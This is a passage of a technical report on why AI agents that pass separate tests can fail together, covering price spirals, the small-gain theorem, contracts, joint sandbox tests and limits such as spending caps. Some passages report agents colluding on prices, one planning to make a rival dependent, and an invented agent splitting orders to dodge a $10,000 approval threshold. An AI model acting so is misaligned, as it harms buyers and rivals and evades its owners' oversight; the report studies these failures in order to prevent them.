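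Newer models have not always behaved better towards other agents. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 took part in fewer price cartels than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then found that Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies in order to control the rival's prices. Such a plan would create a link between a buyer and a seller that neither owner had designed or tested.

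## What the cases share, and why separate tests miss it

The table compares eight of the cases by what passed between the agents, how long a response took, what went wrong, what ended it and how good the evidence is.

| Case | Signal passed | Delay | Kind of failure | What stopped it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bookselling programs, 2011 | Prices | One day per cycle | Runaway price | A reset of one seller's price, presumably by a person | Observed prices, inferred rules |
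| Procurement and pricing pair | Orders and prices | One week per cycle | Runaway price, then a collapse | A full warehouse, then an empty one | Constructed |
| Airline booking system | Reserved seats and sales records | One flight | Steady loss of revenue | No reserved seats left to remove | Mathematics and simulation |
| Ordering agents in a supply chain | Orders and deliveries | Three weeks or more | Swings that grow from shop to factory | The end of the game | Simulated, though companies have seen the effect with human buyers |
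| Trading programs, 6 May 2010 | Trades and prices | A minute for the fund's program, seconds or less for others | Crash | A five-second pause and returning buyers | Observed in detailed records, cause disputed |
| German petrol stations | Prices | Several price changes a day | Settled high prices | Nothing known | Observed margins, inferred software use |
| Language-model sellers | Prices | One round | Settled high prices | Nothing | Simulated |
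| Language-model traders in auctions | None, but each bid anticipates the others | None (a single round) | Missed trades | Does not apply | Simulated |

### Signals that partly reflect the agent's own actions

In most of these cases, an agent used a signal as information about the outside world when its own actions had partly caused the signal. The procurement agent treats a rising price as a sign of shortage, even when its own orders have raised the price. The fund's selling program used trading volume to estimate how many people were willing to buy, but part of that volume came from traders reselling the fund's contracts. In its forecasts, the airline treated low sales of expensive tickets as low demand, although it had reserved few seats for them.

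Each signal had been a reasonable guide in the past, so a test with recorded data looks reassuring. In last year's records, a price increase often came before a shortage, because nobody was yet buying heavily in response to every increase.

The pricing agents and the auction traders are exceptions to this pattern. Sellers kept their prices high partly because their agents had learned how a rival would respond to a cut, and the traders missed deals because they tried to exploit what they knew about each other. So teaching agents to account for their own influence would not prevent every failure in the table.

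The cases also differ in whether the loop was unstable. The prices of the fly book and the constructed part grew because the loop gain was above 1. In the market with two GPT-4 sellers, a disturbance mostly died out within five rounds, but the price returned to a level that was too high. Swings in a supply chain can do damage even if they die out. One extra case of beer became sixteen at the factory, and a few orders later every firm was back to ordering five.

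Some failures among several agents do not come from their interaction. *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-agent security, warns that researchers can easily confuse these with failures that do. It distinguishes interactions that create a failure, amplify it, or leave it largely unchanged. A rough check is to replace the other agents with fixed inputs and see whether the failure remains. With a fixed rival price, each bookselling program sets one sensible price and stays there, so the interaction created the spiral. In Amar's supply chain, the DeepSeek retailer already ordered in irregular batches even though its customers were not agents reacting to it, and the rest of the chain amplified those swings.

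### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on separate tests has four premises:

1. A component test fixes the agent's inputs in advance.
2. Whether two agents fail together depends on both of their responses.
3. For any agent that responds to its counterparty, some counterparty would make the loop unstable.
4. The tester does not know which counterparty the agent will meet.

If all four premises are true, passing a component test cannot show that the pair is safe. This does not establish how likely the pair is to fail, and each premise has exceptions.

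### Scripted counterparties that react

Instead of using a recording, the supplier could script a customer that orders less when the price rises, so that the pricing agent's inputs depend on its own outputs. But this turns the component test into a system test with one assumed partner. The constructed pricing agent would pass with such a customer, even though its price runs away when the manufacturer's agent is the buyer.

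The passing result therefore applies to customers who respond roughly as the script does. Reid and colleagues accept simulated counterparties as a fallback when companies cannot test together, but caution that the results depend strongly on the tester's assumptions about the other companies' agents.

Fixed inputs are even less informative about agents that learn. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Q-learning, the method used in the 2020 pricing simulation. A single program using Q-learning will find the best policy under modest conditions, but when several programs with partly conflicting interests learn at the same time, their policies can cycle and never settle. Even a proof that one agent will learn to behave well may therefore not hold once its counterparty is learning too.

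### Why one agent's response is not enough

The loop gain is the product of both responses, so measuring only one of them isn't enough to determine it. *A Small-Gain Theorem for a Wide Class of Feedback Systems* notes that connecting two control systems in a loop can produce a system with different qualitative properties from either of them. The combined system can be unstable even if each one is stable on its own.

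The premise also holds for failures that don't involve a feedback loop. When two fairness rules blocked a sale, neither company could have predicted the failure from its own agent's estimate of the machine's value, because the sale depended on the ratio between the two agents' estimates.

It does not hold for a bug such as a misplaced decimal point, and component tests remain the cheapest way to find those.

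### How extreme a dangerous counterparty would have to be

If an agent changes its output by *r* percent for each 1% change in its input, the gain around the loop exceeds 1 with any counterparty that changes its own output by more than 1/*r* percent for each 1% change in its input. The manufacturer's agent has a response of 3, so it starts a runaway with any supplier that raises its price by more than a third of a percent for each 1% of extra orders, as many suppliers might. If the agent's response were 0.1, a runaway would require a supplier that raised its price by more than 10% for each 1% of extra orders, which few would do.

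The premise is true of both agents, but only the first one's owner should worry about it. Here the company can use a component test that measures *r* to find out how extreme a counterparty would have to be.

Only an agent that does not respond at all is safe from this failure with every counterparty. A bookseller that charges $52 whatever its rival charges cannot take part in a price spiral, but it also cannot follow a real change in the market. An agent that ignores small changes, reacting only to price movements above 2%, would be stable after a 1% disturbance but could still enter a spiral after a 5% one.

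The premise has to change slightly when prices settle at a high level, because the loop is then stable. An agent that immediately matches price cuts does no harm when its rival keeps cutting anyway, but it can help keep prices high when its rival has learned to expect a response. The German petrol stations, where a single adopter had no effect on margins, fit this pattern.

### Limits on what an agent can do

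A feedback loop can be unstable within the permitted range even when a cap on an agent's output, such as a maximum price of $110, prevents unlimited growth.

Suppose the supplier's agent can only charge between $90 and $110. Under the constructed rules, a 1% increase still sends the price up to $110, where it stays because orders return to plan once the price stops moving. If the price also moves halfway back to $100 every week, it never settles. It goes from one limit to the other and back every eight weeks, and the manufacturer's orders swing between about 750 and 1,370 parts, although the factory always uses 1,000.

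A price cap is even less effective against prices that settle at a high level. In the simulated market, a cap at twice the competitive price would have been $2.94, well above the $1.79 that the agents based on GPT-5.2 charged on average.

Caps can make a separate test sufficient only if the company would accept every outcome inside the limits. If the manufacturer can afford $110 a part indefinitely and has room for the swings in stock, it does not need to know how the supplier's agent behaves within that range. A narrower range is easier to accept, but it limits how far the pricing agent can respond to real changes in costs.

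### When the tester knows the counterparty

The last premise is false when one company owns both agents. The airline owned both the forecasting and seat-reservation components, and Anthropic set up both the shopkeeper and its manager. Such a company can run the agents together, so it relies on separate tests by choice.

Reid and colleagues base their analysis on three kinds of system: those in which one organisation governs every agent, those in which several organisations follow shared rules, and open environments with no common authority. A company can know every counterparty only in the first kind. In a shared marketplace, it may know who the other participants are but be unable to inspect their agents or copy them into a test.

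Knowing today's counterparty is also not enough if its owner can replace the model or change the prompt next week. The counterparty may also be a large group of agents. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which many shopping agents look for the cheapest insurance or energy supplier. A small price cut by one seller brings in many customers, the seller raises its price in response to the demand, and all the agents move to the next seller, which does the same. Each shopping agent would pass a test of finding the lowest price, and none is large enough to cause the problem alone.

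### When a disclosed bound makes separate tests sufficient

Two companies can test their agents separately if each knows a limit on how strongly the other's agent responds. The supplier could keep its pricing rule private and promise only that its agent never changes the price by more than 0.5% for each 1% that orders differ from plan.

The manufacturer can then check its own agent against that number, and neither company needs a copy of the other's agent. If the manufacturer's agent has a response of 3, multiplying the two numbers gives 1.5, so the manufacturer should not connect the agent. If the manufacturer reduces the response to 1.6, the result is 0.8, and a disturbance will die out.

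The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, justifies this method. Here, a system's gain is the largest factor by which it can enlarge any signal that enters it. If two systems are each stable alone and the product of their gains is below 1, the loop they form is stable. Ingalls writes in *A Small-Gain Theorem with Applications to Input/Output Systems* that checking connections between stable systems is perhaps the most common use of such results. The condition does not depend on how long a signal takes to travel between the systems, because a delay does not enlarge the signal.

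Stability alone may not satisfy the manufacturer. With a product of 0.8, a 1% price increase grows to about 5% in total. If the manufacturer's response were 1.9, the product would be 0.95, which is still stable, but the same 1% increase would grow to 22%. With a response of 1, it would grow to 2%. A company that cares about its costs therefore needs a product well below 1.

The bound also has to hold for disturbances of every size. *A Unified Stability Analysis Approach for a Class of Interconnected System* (2015) gives the condition as

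γ₂(γ₁(*s*)) < *s* for every *s* above zero

where *s* is the size of a disturbance, γ₁(*s*) is the most that the first system can turn it into, and γ₂ does the same for the second system. In the parts market where forward buyers place 60% of the orders, a 1% price increase leads to a further increase of 0.9%, which satisfies the condition. A sudden 25% increase leads to a further 25.4%, which violates it. A company that had tested only small changes would have published a bound that was too low.

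Checking every pair is not enough when there are more than two agents. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) extends the theorem by arranging the systems' responses to one another in a matrix. For simple proportional responses, the theorem requires the matrix to have a spectral radius below 1, which means that a disturbance shrinks as it passes repeatedly through the whole network.

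The ten manufacturers each place 7% of the supplier's orders. Each manufacturer's agent has a response of 3, and the supplier responds to that manufacturer's orders with 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.035, so the gain of their loop is 0.105. Each pair passes easily when tested separately. But all ten loops run through the same price, so their gains add up to 1.05 and the price runs away.

The theorem assumes the worst case, so it rejects some pairs that would be safe. A supplier's agent might respond strongly only to very large orders, and a buyer's agent only to very small price changes, so they would never both respond at full strength. A published bound can also be wrong. A tester can measure only the responses to the situations they try, and a language model may respond more strongly to one nobody tried. A bound is more trustworthy if ordinary software around the agent enforces it.

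Disclosure is also less suitable for rival sellers. A bound on instability would not lower a high price that is already stable, and publishing how an agent responds to price cuts might help rivals learn that such cuts are unprofitable.

### Contracts for separate agents

Assume-guarantee reasoning, a method from computer science, applies the same idea to requirements other than stability. Each component has a contract that states an assumption about how the component's surroundings behave and a guarantee that the component must keep whenever the assumption holds (*A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems*, 2023). Engineers can then analyse each component on its own.

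For the parts market, the manufacturer's contract could be:

- **Assumption:** the supplier changes its price by no more than 0.5% for each 1% that orders differ from plan.
- **Guarantee:** an outside price increase of 1% never grows to more than 6% in total.

The manufacturer checks that its agent keeps the guarantee with any supplier that meets the assumption. The supplier checks that its own agent meets the assumption whatever orders it receives. If both checks pass, the pair keeps the guarantee. An agent with a response of 1.6 would pass, and one with a response of 1.9 would fail.

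*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) points out that the simplest rule of this kind does not support circular reasoning. The example avoids circularity because the supplier's promise does not depend on the manufacturer's behavior. Promises about price levels are harder to handle because they can depend on each other. Suppose the manufacturer promises to order fewer than 1,100 parts as long as the price stays below $110, and the supplier promises to keep the price below $110 as long as orders stay below 1,100. If both agents keep their promises and the first price is low enough, the reasoning works one week at a time, because this week's price limits this week's order, which limits next week's price. But if a jump in the supplier's costs takes the price to $112, neither promise applies any more, and the contracts no longer limit what happens next.

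*Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) notes that designing contracts, especially for circular reasoning, is much harder than using existing ones. Someone has to find a pair of assumptions that both sides can accept.

Still, such contracts would have improved the component tests in the constructed example. To check its promise, the supplier has to try every series of orders that the assumption allows, including 1,090 parts every week. The pricing agent responds to that series with prices of $104.40, $109.00 and $113.80, the third of which breaks the supplier's promise. Testing on last year's orders would not have revealed this, because high and low weeks roughly cancelled out.

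### Accidents without a broken part

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, reached a similar conclusion in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. Their parts interact in ways that nobody foresees. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next and leaves little time or slack for anyone to intervene.

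The bookselling programs were loosely coupled, since a day passed between price changes and nobody had to buy the book. The trading programs of 2010 were tightly coupled, and the five-second pause gave traders some slack. Perrow also warned that safety devices can cause accidents by making a system more complex. The trading firms' own limits fit this warning, because they took buyers out of the market just as the price was falling. Perrow's accidents usually start with several small failures of equipment or staff, whereas the agents in the constructed case work perfectly throughout.

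In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that reliability and safety are different properties. Accidents can happen even when no component fails, so making every part more reliable does not necessarily make the whole safer. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the software mistook a brief signal from the landing legs as they unfolded for a touchdown, and shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. In that account, the legs and the software both behaved as specified, but the designers had not allowed for this interaction.

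In 2015, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, applied a similar idea to machine learning. It described hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. On a shopping page, for example, one system might choose the products and another the reviews. Improving the first changes what users click on, which changes the data the second learns from. The paper suggested that the same could happen between stock-market models at two investment companies, which is close to what regulators had described in the 2010 crash.

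These accounts support the premise that failure depends on how the parts respond to one another. According to the four-premise argument, a company may be unable to fix the problem by studying its own part more carefully, because the missing information belongs to somebody else.

### The evaluation gap for AI agents

By 2025, researchers were applying this concern to AI agents in general. Hammond and colleagues, a group of more than 40, wrote that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They sort failures by the agents' goals and what people want from the system. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation where people want the agents to compete.

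The runaway in the parts market fits none of these neatly, because buyer and seller trade successfully every week and both follow their rules. It fits better under what Hammond and colleagues call destabilising dynamics, one of seven conditions that can lead to failure. Such dynamics include feedback loops. They also include phase transitions, in which a small change, such as the arrival of a new agent, abruptly alters how the whole system behaves. The parts market reaches the threshold for such a transition when forward buyers place two thirds of the orders.

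In 2026, Reid and colleagues gave the name "agent-system evaluation gap" to the possibility that agents pass their individual evaluations and still fail as a system. A "joint evaluation gap" arises when the agents belong to different organisations and no participant can evaluate the whole system. One reason, which Hammond and colleagues had already identified, is that developers may need to test their agents together but worry about revealing commercially sensitive information.

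The gap is hard to close even for a company that owns every agent. Reid and colleagues point out that the number of possible states grows rapidly with the number of agents, that agents adapt to one another during the test, and that two runs from the same starting point can end differently. A system test covers only the agents, starting conditions and number of rounds that the tester chose, so passing it doesn't prove the system is safe either.

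Existing benchmarks for single agents do not solve this problem. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 such benchmarks and other safety tests for agents, and concluded that evaluations of single agents cannot predict dynamics such as collusion and cascading failures. They also compared twelve models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models consistently. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The benchmarks measure different risks, so they need not agree, but a buyer who is told that a supplier's agent is "safe" would first have to ask which test it passed, and then consider how the two agents might interact.

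*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves a related claim about what agents can do. Suppose one agent can read suppliers' sealed bids but cannot send messages outside the company, and another can send messages but cannot read the bids. Neither can leak a bid alone, but together they can. The paper proves that this can happen whenever a forbidden result requires two abilities at once, so validating components separately gives no formal guarantee about the system.

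That conclusion does not apply to every kind of safety. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability from separate checks if each check produces a bound on the agent's response. The two results are compatible because they concern different properties, and because the theorem requires information about how the parts fit together that an ordinary pass-or-fail result does not contain.

### Whether the specification was simply incomplete

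One objection is that calling these failures "emergent" makes ordinary carelessness sound mysterious. If the supplier had specified that its price must not rise more than 20% in a quarter, a component test with high orders would have caught the problem.

The objection to the word "emergent" is right. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) follows a common definition under which nobody can deduce or explain emergent behaviour from the behaviour of the single components. By that standard, the price of the fly book was not emergent, because anyone who knew both multipliers could have predicted it to within a few dollars. But each seller was sure to know only its own multiplier, which was not enough to predict the price.

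The requirement missing from the constructed example is that the product of the two responses stay below 1. Someone can always write a missing requirement afterwards, but this one applies to the pair, and nobody had the job of writing a specification for the pair.

A company also could not protect itself by writing a complete specification for its own agent, since only an agent that does not respond, or that stays within a harmlessly narrow range, is safe with every counterparty. A company that wants a responsive agent has to leave some of its behavior unspecified. It is still reasonable to blame the company for leaving out an easy precaution such as a price ceiling, which is why the bookselling case looks more like negligence than the parts market does.

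The objection is strongest for the supply-chain experiments. A language model that orders nothing for two weeks and then orders 24 units has a poor ordering policy, and its owner could find that out in a component test with steady demand.

### How much evidence comes from deployed AI agents

A more serious objection is that almost none of the evidence comes from AI agents doing real work. The bookselling and trading programs followed fixed rules, the petrol software was not built on language models, and nearly all the experiments with language models were simulations. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems "remains limited", and that it is unclear how far research on conventional software and earlier forms of AI applies to agents built on language models.

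A loop with a gain of 1.2 grows whether a formula or a language model produces the responses. But only measurement can show how strongly language-model agents respond, and the results so far are mixed. Shop owners in the simulated town of Lakeside hardly changed a price, while ordering agents in several supply-chain experiments overreacted to small changes in demand. The argument is therefore a reason to test a particular pair before connecting it, but a much weaker basis for predicting how many pairs will fail.

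The International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026, before many of the experiments described here. Those experiments have added much evidence about what language-model agents can do to one another, but little about working companies. The closest to field evidence comes from Anthropic's shop, where two agents exchanged praise all night, and AI Village, where four agents searched for a list that did not exist. Both were real deployments, but small and run as experiments.

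Other research on groups of agents concerns attacks. Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to malicious instructions in a simulated marketplace, but that single malicious messages spread through a larger network of agents, where even GPT-5 struggled. This suggests that good results in a small setting may not carry over to a larger one. However, the two findings involve different models, and attacks require an adversary, while feedback loops do not.

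Field evidence may be scarce for at least two reasons. The first is that suitable pairs of agents may still be rare. Reid and colleagues write that Walmart's negotiating agents, supplied by Pactum, deal with people on the supplier's side, and that the carriers in an automated freight exchange are also mostly people. A person who receives a third unusually large order in a row may call the buyer to check. If this is the main reason, failures should become more common as suppliers automate too.

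Companies may also be keeping failures to themselves. Reid and colleagues note that public incident databases record harm only after it becomes public, and that concern for their reputation discourages companies from reporting the less dramatic failures they find internally. Some companies may not know they have had a failure. If a manufacturer pays 5% too much because two agents have been reacting to each other, it sees only a higher price from its supplier. It would need the supplier's records to tell whether the agents or a change in the market caused the increase.

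## Tests and limits that can catch a loop

A manufacturer has its best chance of finding a loop before deployment, when it can change one price and watch how both agents respond. It can also limit what its own agent may do, which helps even if nobody finds the loop.

### A disturbance test for the parts pair

The test runs in a sandbox, a closed copy of the system where the agents trade without exchanging real money or goods.

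1. Connect copies of both agents, with the order forms, delivery times and stock records they will use in practice. Switch off price ceilings and spending caps, because they could hide a runaway by stopping it.
2. Start at $100 and 1,000 parts a week, and wait until the price has stayed within 0.5% for ten weeks. If it never does, the pair has already failed.
3. Replace one week's price with $101, then leave the agents alone.
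4. Divide each price change by the change one trip round the loop earlier. This ratio is the loop gain.
5. Repeat with a price cut of 1%, and with increases of 5% and 25%.
6. Repeat with slower deliveries, later reactions, a larger share of orders from similar agents, and different counterparties.
7. Switch the limits back on and run everything again.

The manufacturer should decide in advance how much growth it can accept. If it allows a 1% increase to grow to 3% at most, the gain has to stay below about 0.67, because the total is roughly 1% ÷ (1 − gain). The table applies this rule to the constructed procurement agent, which orders about 3% more for each 1% increase in price.

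| Supplier's price increase for each 1% of extra orders | Gain per trip | What a 1% increase grows to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 | No limit | Blocked |
| 0.3% | 0.9 | 10.5% | Blocked |
| 0.2% | 0.6 | 2.5% | Passed |
| 0.2%, one week late | 0.6 | 2.5%, in twice as many weeks | Passed |

In the last row, nothing happens in the first week after the change, so a tester who stopped after a week would record a gain of zero. The larger increases in step 5 matter because some loops absorb small disturbances but amplify large ones, as the parts market does when forward buyers place 60% of the orders.

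Delays can also make a stable pair unstable. Suppose the two responses multiply to 0.9 and the price also closes half of its gap from $100 every week. After a 1% increase, the price swings around $100, and the swings halve about every 13 weeks. If the pricing agent uses week-old order figures, the swings grow by about 9% a week instead. The small-gain theorem does not rule this out, because a price swing that alternates up and down every week comes back 1.2 times as large in this pair.

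Agents built on language models add noise, since identical runs can end very differently, as they did in the Beer Game. The tester therefore needs to compare the average of several runs with the price increase to the average of several runs without it. Suppose the weekly price change varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 32 runs of each kind, the difference between the averages has a typical error of 0.5 percentage points. For a 1% increase, the error in the gain is then 0.5, which is too large to distinguish a safe pair from a runaway one. A 5% increase reduces the error to 0.1 with the same number of runs, while a 1% increase would need 800 runs of each kind to reach that error.

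A measured gain of 0.6 with an error of 0.1 should not count as a pass, because the true gain could easily be above 0.67. The tester should run more games or reduce one agent's response.

Prices that settle too high will pass this test. To find them, the tester needs a separate requirement, such as a maximum margin over the supplier's cost.

### Staged testing and planted faults

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, recommends approaching deployment in four stages: simple simulations, a realistic sandbox, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*). Each stage exposes the company to more harm than the one before. If the results of one stage disagree with earlier results, the company should find out why before going further.

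Reid and colleagues point out that a pilot can hide coordination problems because people supervise it more closely than they will the finished system. In the parts pair, an employee who cut every unusual increase in orders by half would reduce the gain from 1.5 to about 0.75. The pilot would look stable, but the gain would return to 1.5 when the employee stopped checking. The pilot should therefore include a period with only as much supervision as the company plans to keep.

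The institute's 2026 report adds fault injection, which means deliberately breaking something during a test. Reid and colleagues suggest making an agent unavailable, delaying replies, corrupting a message, or giving agents contradictory information. The tester then checks whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it, or recovers.

A planted fault can reveal a danger that a small price change does not. In the version of the parts pair with a gain of 0.75, a 1% price increase ends at $104. If a typing error turns one order for 1,000 parts into 10,000, the pricing agent raises the price to $316. In a component test, the price would stay there. In the sandbox, the procurement agent responds by ordering 5,623 parts, which raises the price to $750. The loop is stable, but the price eventually settles at $10,000, so a threefold increase has become a hundredfold one.

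The 2025 report includes a similar exercise for an invented manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads a sales figure. The tester plants the wrong figure, 105,000 units, and adds up what it costs in materials, overtime and shipping. A manager then tries to trace the resulting plans back to that figure, and the tester records how long it takes. Measuring the tracing time is useful for loops too, because a price that doubles every three days leaves little time to investigate.

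### Where a simulation can mislead

The supplier in the sandbox may not behave like the real one. The 2026 report suggests simulating a range of plausible counterparties, which could include copies of the company's own agent. Unlike a single guess, a range shows how strongly a supplier would have to respond before the pair failed. But copies of one agent are a poor substitute for this range because they are likely to share its habits. Small differences in wording also matter. According to Reid and colleagues, changing a prompt or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent, and they advise rewording prompts to see whether the joint behaviour changes.

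A simulation can also leave out the action that causes the trouble. In another of their invented examples, one agent at a retailer tries to keep products in stock and another tries to keep cash available. The second agent requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000. The first then splits large orders into several of $9,999. A sandbox that allowed only one order per product per day would never reveal this order splitting.

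Rare failures are easy to miss. If a pair of agents fails in one run out of 100, a tester who does 30 runs has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. The tester would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The 2025 report recommends stress tests to catch such failures because they create rare conditions deliberately.

It also proposes multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor to estimate the rate in deployment. That does not work if the simulation had no failures, because any multiple of zero is zero. The tester could instead multiply the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the results. After 30 runs without a failure, that rate is about 10%, which would be far too high for most purchasing systems.

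Even a faithful simulation goes out of date, partly because the agents change the market they enter. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its test in a marketplace with a handful of similar agents. Six months later, dozens of agents have adapted their strategies and compete for the same scarce slots. In the parts market, the gain rises from 0.3 to 1.05 if the share of orders from forward-buying agents grows from 20% to 70%, even though no agent has changed. A company should therefore also retest when a large supplier automates or when many other buyers adopt similar agents.

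### Limits that work without predicting the loop

No test covers every counterparty, so a company also needs limits that apply whether or not it has found the loop. The 2025 report recommends controlling what an agent can do rather than what it thinks, the way companies limit how much an employee may spend without approval. The limits below act on different parts of the loop.

| Limit | Effect on the loop | Cost in normal times | What it leaves | Evidence |
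|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price floor and ceiling | No further change at the limit, same gain inside it | Blocks large price changes that are justified | Swings and high prices inside the range | Calculation |
| Spending cap | Makes orders fall as the price rises, once spending reaches the cap | Too few parts when prices rise for good reason | A runaway below the cap | Simulated Beer Games |
| Smaller price changes | Lowers the pricing agent's response and the gain | Prices follow real demand less closely | Loops with a more responsive buyer | Calculation |
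| Slower updates | Fewer trips a month, same gain | Late reactions to real news | The runaway itself, and sometimes larger swings | Recommended only |
| Price anchored to cost | Lowers the response and pulls the price back | Less profit when demand is strong | Loops in which the cost depends on the other agent | Calculation |
| Alarm on joint behaviour | None until a person acts | Staff time and false alarms | Slow loops and ignored alarms | Recommended only |
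| Halt that a person must lift | No trips during the halt, same gain afterwards | Missed purchases and sales | A new runaway after the restart | One automatic pause in 2010, effect disputed |

Only the spending cap has support from experiments with language-model agents. Long and colleagues found that budget caps reduced costs in the Beer Game, but prices there were fixed, so their result is little evidence about price spirals. The calculations use rules whose exact form is known, but a language model may respond differently from week to week. Reid and colleagues did not test their controls. They present them as options for companies to consider and acknowledge that it is hard to decide where to set limits on an agent's activity.

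**Spending caps.** Suppose the manufacturer's agent may spend at most $120,000 a week, 20% more than usual. In the fourth week after the first price increase, the agent's rule would have it order 1,163 parts at $114 each, but the cap limits it to 1,052. The smaller order slows the price increase, and the price levels off at $120, where 1,000 parts cost $120,000. If the price instead rose to $150 because the supplier's costs had gone up, the same cap would buy only 800 parts a week, and the factory would run short.

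A weekly cap is safer than a limit on each order because it counts the parts of a split order together. The software also has to check the cap at the moment of purchase. In an invented case in the 2026 report, a buyer mistakenly authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one.

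**Smaller and slower updates.** If the pricing agent makes only half of each calculated change, the gain drops from 1.5 to 0.75, and the price levels off at $104 after a 1% increase. If the agent makes full changes once a month instead of once a week, the gain is still 1.5 and the price climbs through the same steps more slowly.

Reid and colleagues recommend mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, and expect them to damp feedback as well as slow it. In the calculation with week-old order figures, however, a delay made the swings grow, which gives some reason to doubt the damping. A delay is still useful if somebody uses the extra time to step in.

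**Prices anchored to cost.** Suppose the supplier's cost plus its normal margin is $100, and the pricing agent gives equal weight to this figure and to its usual response to orders. After a 1% increase, the price peaks at about 1.25% above $100, falls to 0.7% below it, and then settles. Any weight above one third on the cost-based price stabilises this pair. The supplier gives up some profit when demand is strong, and a price that stays near cost is less useful for deciding who gets scarce parts.

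The manufacturer cannot impose this on its supplier, but it can do something similar with its own agent. If the agent bases its orders mainly on what the factory will use, and only a little on recent price changes, the gain falls in the same way. But the manufacturer then saves less by buying before a real price increase.

**Alarms on joint behaviour.** An alarm on price alone reacts late. If it were set to sound when the price is 20% above normal, it would go off in week 5 of the parts runaway, at $123. An alarm that sounds when price and orders have both risen for three weeks in a row would go off in week 2, at $105. If price and orders each moved up or down at random, this pattern would appear about once in 64 weeks. False alarms would be more common in practice, because growing demand also raises both.

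People start to ignore alarms when too many are false. The 2026 report recommends capping each reviewer's workload and inserting known bad cases among the real ones to measure how many the reviewers notice. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent so that they can act on an alarm.

**Halts.** If both agents in the parts pair stop for a week and the manufacturer buys its usual 1,000 parts at the last price, the price has not changed when they restart, so the procurement agent orders 1,000 parts and the climb ends. But the price stays at the level it had reached, and the next small increase starts another climb. A halt that ends automatically would therefore let the price rise in stages. Requiring a person to lift the halt helps only if that person first looks for the cause and changes one of the rules.

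For the parts pair, a reasonable combination is to reduce one agent's response until the measured gain is well below 1, and to add a weekly spending cap in case the measurement is wrong. The reduced response does little harm on most days, and the cap has no effect until spending gets near it.

### When different companies own the agents

Who can run the disturbance test differs between the three kinds of system that Reid and colleagues distinguish.

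Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can test them together whenever it likes. The 2025 report imagines a retailer with separate agents for forecasting demand, ordering stock and setting prices. When a video makes old games consoles popular, the forecasting agent predicts a 300% rise in demand. The ordering agent buys heavily, assuming that prices will stay the same, but the pricing agent raises them by 250%, and the consoles arrive just as customers stop buying. As a simple check, Reid and colleagues suggest running a simulation in which every agent predicts what the others will do before each action. The tester then compares the predictions with what happens. In this example, the ordering agent's prediction would not match the price rise, so the tester could spot the problem before the retailer paid for any stock.

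Under federated governance, shared rules can require all members to take part in joint tests, and a marketplace operator can provide the sandbox. Reid and colleagues write that several projects are developing such sandboxes, but they consider the methods for testing agents with truly conflicting goals unfinished.

In open environments, which have no common authority, a company may not know who owns the agent on the other side, or even whether it is an agent. The company can only test against counterparties it has invented.

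A manufacturer and a supplier that trade directly could move from an open environment to federated governance by adding a clause to their contract. The clause might require a joint test before either side connects an agent, and another after any major change. When many customers buy the same purchasing agent, the software vendor can help. Each customer sees only its own orders, but the vendor knows how many copies it has sold and could test ten of them together against one pricing agent.

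### What companies could disclose

Companies can run a joint test without showing each other their agents. Each could submit its agent to a neutral tester, who would run them together and report only whether the pair passed. This would still leak some information if one side could keep submitting altered versions. A manufacturer could submit buying agents of different strengths and use the results to narrow down the supplier's response. If that response lies between 0 and 1, seven well-chosen tests would be enough to locate it to within 0.01. The tester should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a good reason for each.

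Without a neutral tester, each company could tell its counterparty:

- the most its agent will change a price or order in response to a given change
- how often the agent updates
- whether hard limits exist, but not where they are
- when it replaces the model or changes the rules.

The first item allows a check based on the small-gain theorem. The value of a limit should stay private, since a seller that knows the buyer's maximum can aim for it. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could help by letting an agent prove a claim, such as that it has enough money, without revealing its bank balance. In principle, a supplier could use these methods to prove that its pricing rule stays within a promised bound, although nobody appears to have tried this with pricing agents.

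Sharing test results with a customer carries less risk of collusion than sharing them with rivals. The neutral tester should therefore keep each seller's results from its rivals, because a shared report on how their agents respond to one another could discourage price cuts.

### What a marketplace operator can do

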